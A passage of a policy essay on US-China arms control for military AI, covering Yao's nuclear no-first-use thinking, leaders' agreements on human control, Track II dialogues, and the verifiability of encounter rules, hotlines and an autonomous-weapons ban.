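The United States and China could probably agree on rules for how their uncrewed ships and aircraft operate near each other, and on ways to warn each other when something goes wrong. They have already agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is much less likely, because neither side could check the other's software. In her known remarks, Yao has not said which of these measures she would support, but her writing on nuclear weapons gives some idea of how she thinks about arms control.

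### Yao on nuclear weapons

Yao's 2005 paper *Chinese Nuclear Policy and the Future of Minimum Deterrence* explains why China keeps a small nuclear force and promises never to use it first. The force exists to deter a nuclear attack, so it needs only enough weapons to survive a first strike and hit back, and building more would waste money.

Yao thinks outsiders pay too much attention to the size of China's nuclear force and should try "to understand the underlying logic, not to guess at the numbers". China may add a few warheads only because it has recalculated how many would survive an attack. A shift from deterring wars to planning to win them would matter even if the number stayed the same. Yao is in effect asking for openness about doctrine more than about weapons, though a rival has to take doctrine largely on trust. Secrecy about numbers suits the weaker side, because an enemy that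 doesn't know how many missiles it faces will find it harder to destroy them all.

That problem arose in April 2013, when a Chinese defence white paper left out the no-first-use pledge. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested in the *New York Times* that the omission might mean China was rethinking the pledge. In *China Will Not Change Its Nuclear Policy* (2013), Yao replied that the white paper had a narrower theme than earlier ones and therefore no section on defence policy. She added that its account of how the missile force would act under nuclear threat or attack was consistent with the pledge. Acton (2013) hoped she was right but was "not entirely convinced".

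Yao admitted in the same article that the pledge had critics in China, who feared that American conventional weapons could destroy much of the country's nuclear force and that missile defences could stop the rest. To ease these fears, she proposed dialogues on nuclear policy, a no-first-use agreement among all the nuclear powers, and a binding limit or ban on the use of nuclear weapons. None of these proposals would cap the number of weapons.

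Yao has not publicly applied this approach to AI, so what follows is an inference. The approach would suggest that the two countries first explain what they intend to let machines do, then restrict particular uses before they try to count weapons. But a no-first-use pledge suits nuclear weapons better than AI, because everyone would know if a nuclear weapon had exploded, while the victims of a drone strike can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

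In both Yao's 2005 paper and her 2019 remark about casualties, protection makes force easier to use. She wrote in the paper that a missile shield would free Americans from the fear of Chinese retaliation and let them "intervene more readily" over Taiwan. Her remedy was for nuclear states to "share a certain degree of insecurity" by accepting that they were vulnerable. It is hard to see how this would work with robots, since a government would have to leave its own soldiers exposed on purpose.

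### What the two governments have agreed and refused

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, has written that the PLA declined American requests to discuss the risks of military AI, though his is only one side's account. President Biden and President Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, and their diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024. In the podcast *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

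Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States conceded little by agreeing. It had already promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of such decisions in a 2022 UN paper, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

Shanahan, a retired American general, points out that the Lima agreement isn't binding. He is more worried about what happens before the decision to launch. Sensors, intelligence reports and staff plans all shape what a president knows, and AI may influence any of them without the president realizing it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many other networks feed into them. A leader could therefore comply with the agreement and still order a launch because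 a program had misread a radar signal.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter from AI Safety in China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start a new dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, a purpose that has little to do with either country's weapons. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

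Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides scheduled another round of talks for November and agreed to set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents", Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Xinhua did not say whether an incident between the two armed forces would count. If the trade officials who held the first session also run the channel, it will be better suited to handling a cyberattack by criminals than a collision between naval drones.

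Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the Lima agreement because it would cover drones and targeting software as well as nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean very little, since a commander who approves a list of target types in the morning could count as involved in every strike that afternoon.

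Both countries have been warier of multilateral agreements. In 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI, and 35 signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign, although the Chinese delegate told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*. Jin writes that China found the phrase "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would entrench the West's lead, and wanted room to catch up. He thinks the United States wanted to protect its lead and avoid transparency, though a Chinese newspaper is not a reliable source on American motives. He adds that both countries had reason to decline because military AI is too secret for anyone to verify compliance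 and the declaration was too general to deal with specific dangers. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An agreement between the two countries alone therefore seems more likely than one they both join with dozens of others.

### What the unofficial talks have produced

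Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Chinese scholars.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the two teams and described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under human oversight. They also discussed whether to put some targets off limits and whether to forbid attacks that corrupt a weapon's training data. Fu thought that countries would struggle to agree on a total ban. The Chinese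 team suggested grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated. Neither Fu nor Allen names Yao as a participant, and her place on the Tsinghua centre's academic committee does not show that she was one.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records that by early 2024 the teams also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle that November. The talks may have helped, since the participants wanted to prepare the way for official negotiations. But the American government had held this position since at least 2022, so the experts may only have discovered that their governments already agreed.

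The teams have also published three reports on terminology. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, rather than negotiating common ones. This could prevent misunderstandings, though it doesn't settle any disagreement. If China warned of an exercise with "autonomous" aircraft, for example, an American officer could look up what the PLA means by the word.

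### What to govern first

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a member of the American team, tries to work out which dangers the two countries should address first. She divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases. The crisis starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use the technology. The machine then acts, its action does harm, and the injured state responds, perhaps with AI weapons that can also fail.

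Sisson compares three ways to rank such crises:

- by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of the harm;
- by the number of scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis;
- by how soon the technology will be ready for military use.

She finds a flaw in each. There is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, some scenarios are impossible to foresee, and predictions about technology need constant revision.

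An example with invented numbers shows how much the unknown probabilities matter. Suppose a false nuclear warning has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a war that kills a million people, and a clash between naval drones has a 1-in-5 chance of leading to 50 deaths. The expected deaths are 1,000 for the false warning and 10 for the clash, so preventing the false warning takes priority. If the chance of nuclear war is instead one in a million, its expected deaths fall to 1 and the drones come first. No one can say which estimate is closer. Ranking by readiness avoids the calculation and would probably put the drones first, because navies already have them.

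Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, welcomes Sisson's effort but thinks the main problem is political (Xiao 2025). She describes a security dilemma in which each country arms to protect itself, which frightens the other and leaves both less safe. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and suggests that each side identify areas too sensitive for cooperation, and that the two then start with safer topics such as best practices.

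Trust probably does not have to come first. The Lima agreement, which Xiao herself praises as a precedent, came at a time of deep mistrust. David Edelman, a participant in the same dialogue, says it has survived on mutual interest, not mutual trust. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the rivalry is more than a security dilemma, because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance of power in their own favour. If he is right, better mutual understanding would remove only some of the tension. Sisson's approach has the advantage that two governments can use it while they still distrust each other.

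### Four possible measures

| Measure | Does it need a shared definition? | Can the other side check it? | What secrets does it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Only of the decision to launch | No | None as a promise, but inspections would expose nuclear command systems |
| Conduct rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Of safe distances and manoeuvres, not of autonomy | Mostly, with radar and cameras | Few |
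| Notification and incident hotlines | Of which exercises and incidents count | Partly | Some plans and technical failures |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Yes, and a precise one | Hardly at all | Weapon software and test results |

The ban does worst on all three questions. China's five criteria would make it very narrow, and the United States opposes a binding ban. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, explains that compliance would be hard to check because much of the relevant software also has civilian uses, and a drone that carries it looks the same as one that doesn't. Inspectors would need to study the inside of the weapon, and what they learned could help an enemy deceive it. Yang reported that Robin Geiss, the UN disarmament researcher, has proposed that the two countries pause before crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists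 would define. A pause would also be hard to check, because each side would have to know how far the other had got.

Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the nuclear promise either, but each has its own reason to keep it, because no leader gains by letting a computer start a nuclear war. Kahl would add a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, wants to extend the promise to other nuclear powers and perhaps to other strategic weapons, but he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

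Rules for encounters are easier to check because they concern behaviour that both sides can see. Suppose an American and a Chinese uncrewed vessel meet in the South China Sea, and the rules require them to stay 500 metres apart and not to aim weapons radar at each other. Each navy can record whether the other's vessel complied, regardless of the software controlling it. The two countries could build on the rules they agreed in 2014 for encounters between their military ships and aircraft, although each has since accused the other of dangerous manoeuvres.

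Kahl also wants both sides to promise that a human will authorise any use of weapons in such encounters. That promise would do more to prevent a shooting than any minimum distance, but nobody on the other ship could tell whether a human had given the order.

A hotline would help after an accident. Qi thinks its purpose should be limited to establishing whether a dangerous malfunction is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it. The two sides would exchange a few facts, such as the time of the incident, the systems affected, how sure they are of the cause and what they have done to contain it, and leave blame for later. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from Khrushchev. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 ended none of their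 disputes, but she writes that it more than once gave leaders a few hours to think. Time to think also mattered in Lin-Greenberg's war games.

But a hotline only helps if both sides are willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. A military may also prefer not to report a malfunction that would embarrass it or reveal a weakness. Advance notice of exercises, which Kahl recommends for drone swarms, is less awkward because it doesn't involve admitting fault, and the other side can often detect an unannounced exercise.

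### Rivalry and the risk of accidents

In July 2026, Xi told China's top leaders to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). The United States is also arming itself with AI. Around the time of the Shenzhen summit, it placed new restrictions on AI chips, which analysts told CNA were one of several threats to the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Neither government is likely to accept limits on a technology it regards as essential to future military power.

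It is also unclear how much authority the PLA's commanders will keep. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches of the army's official newspaper to find statements that a human commander has the final say over AI. The number of articles with such statements rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number about AI in general rose 2.6-fold. These counts show what the army endorses but don't measure what officers do.

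Over the same period, Xi removed many of the people meant to exercise this judgment. By January 2026, five of the six members he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, and there was no chief of the Joint Staff. A promise of human control is worth less if the humans are inexperienced or afraid to overrule a machine their leader favours. The purges could also make it harder to find a Chinese officer with the standing to negotiate rules or answer a hotline.

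Yet the spread of uncrewed forces gives both countries more reason to prevent accidents. If each side operates 10 drones in the same area, 100 pairs of opposing drones could meet, and if each operates 30, the number rises to 900. Xi's policy therefore makes a ban less likely but rules for encounters more useful. Such rules could stop a collision or false alarm from turning into a war that neither government wants, though they would do much less to prevent the deliberate choice to fight that worried Yao in 2019.
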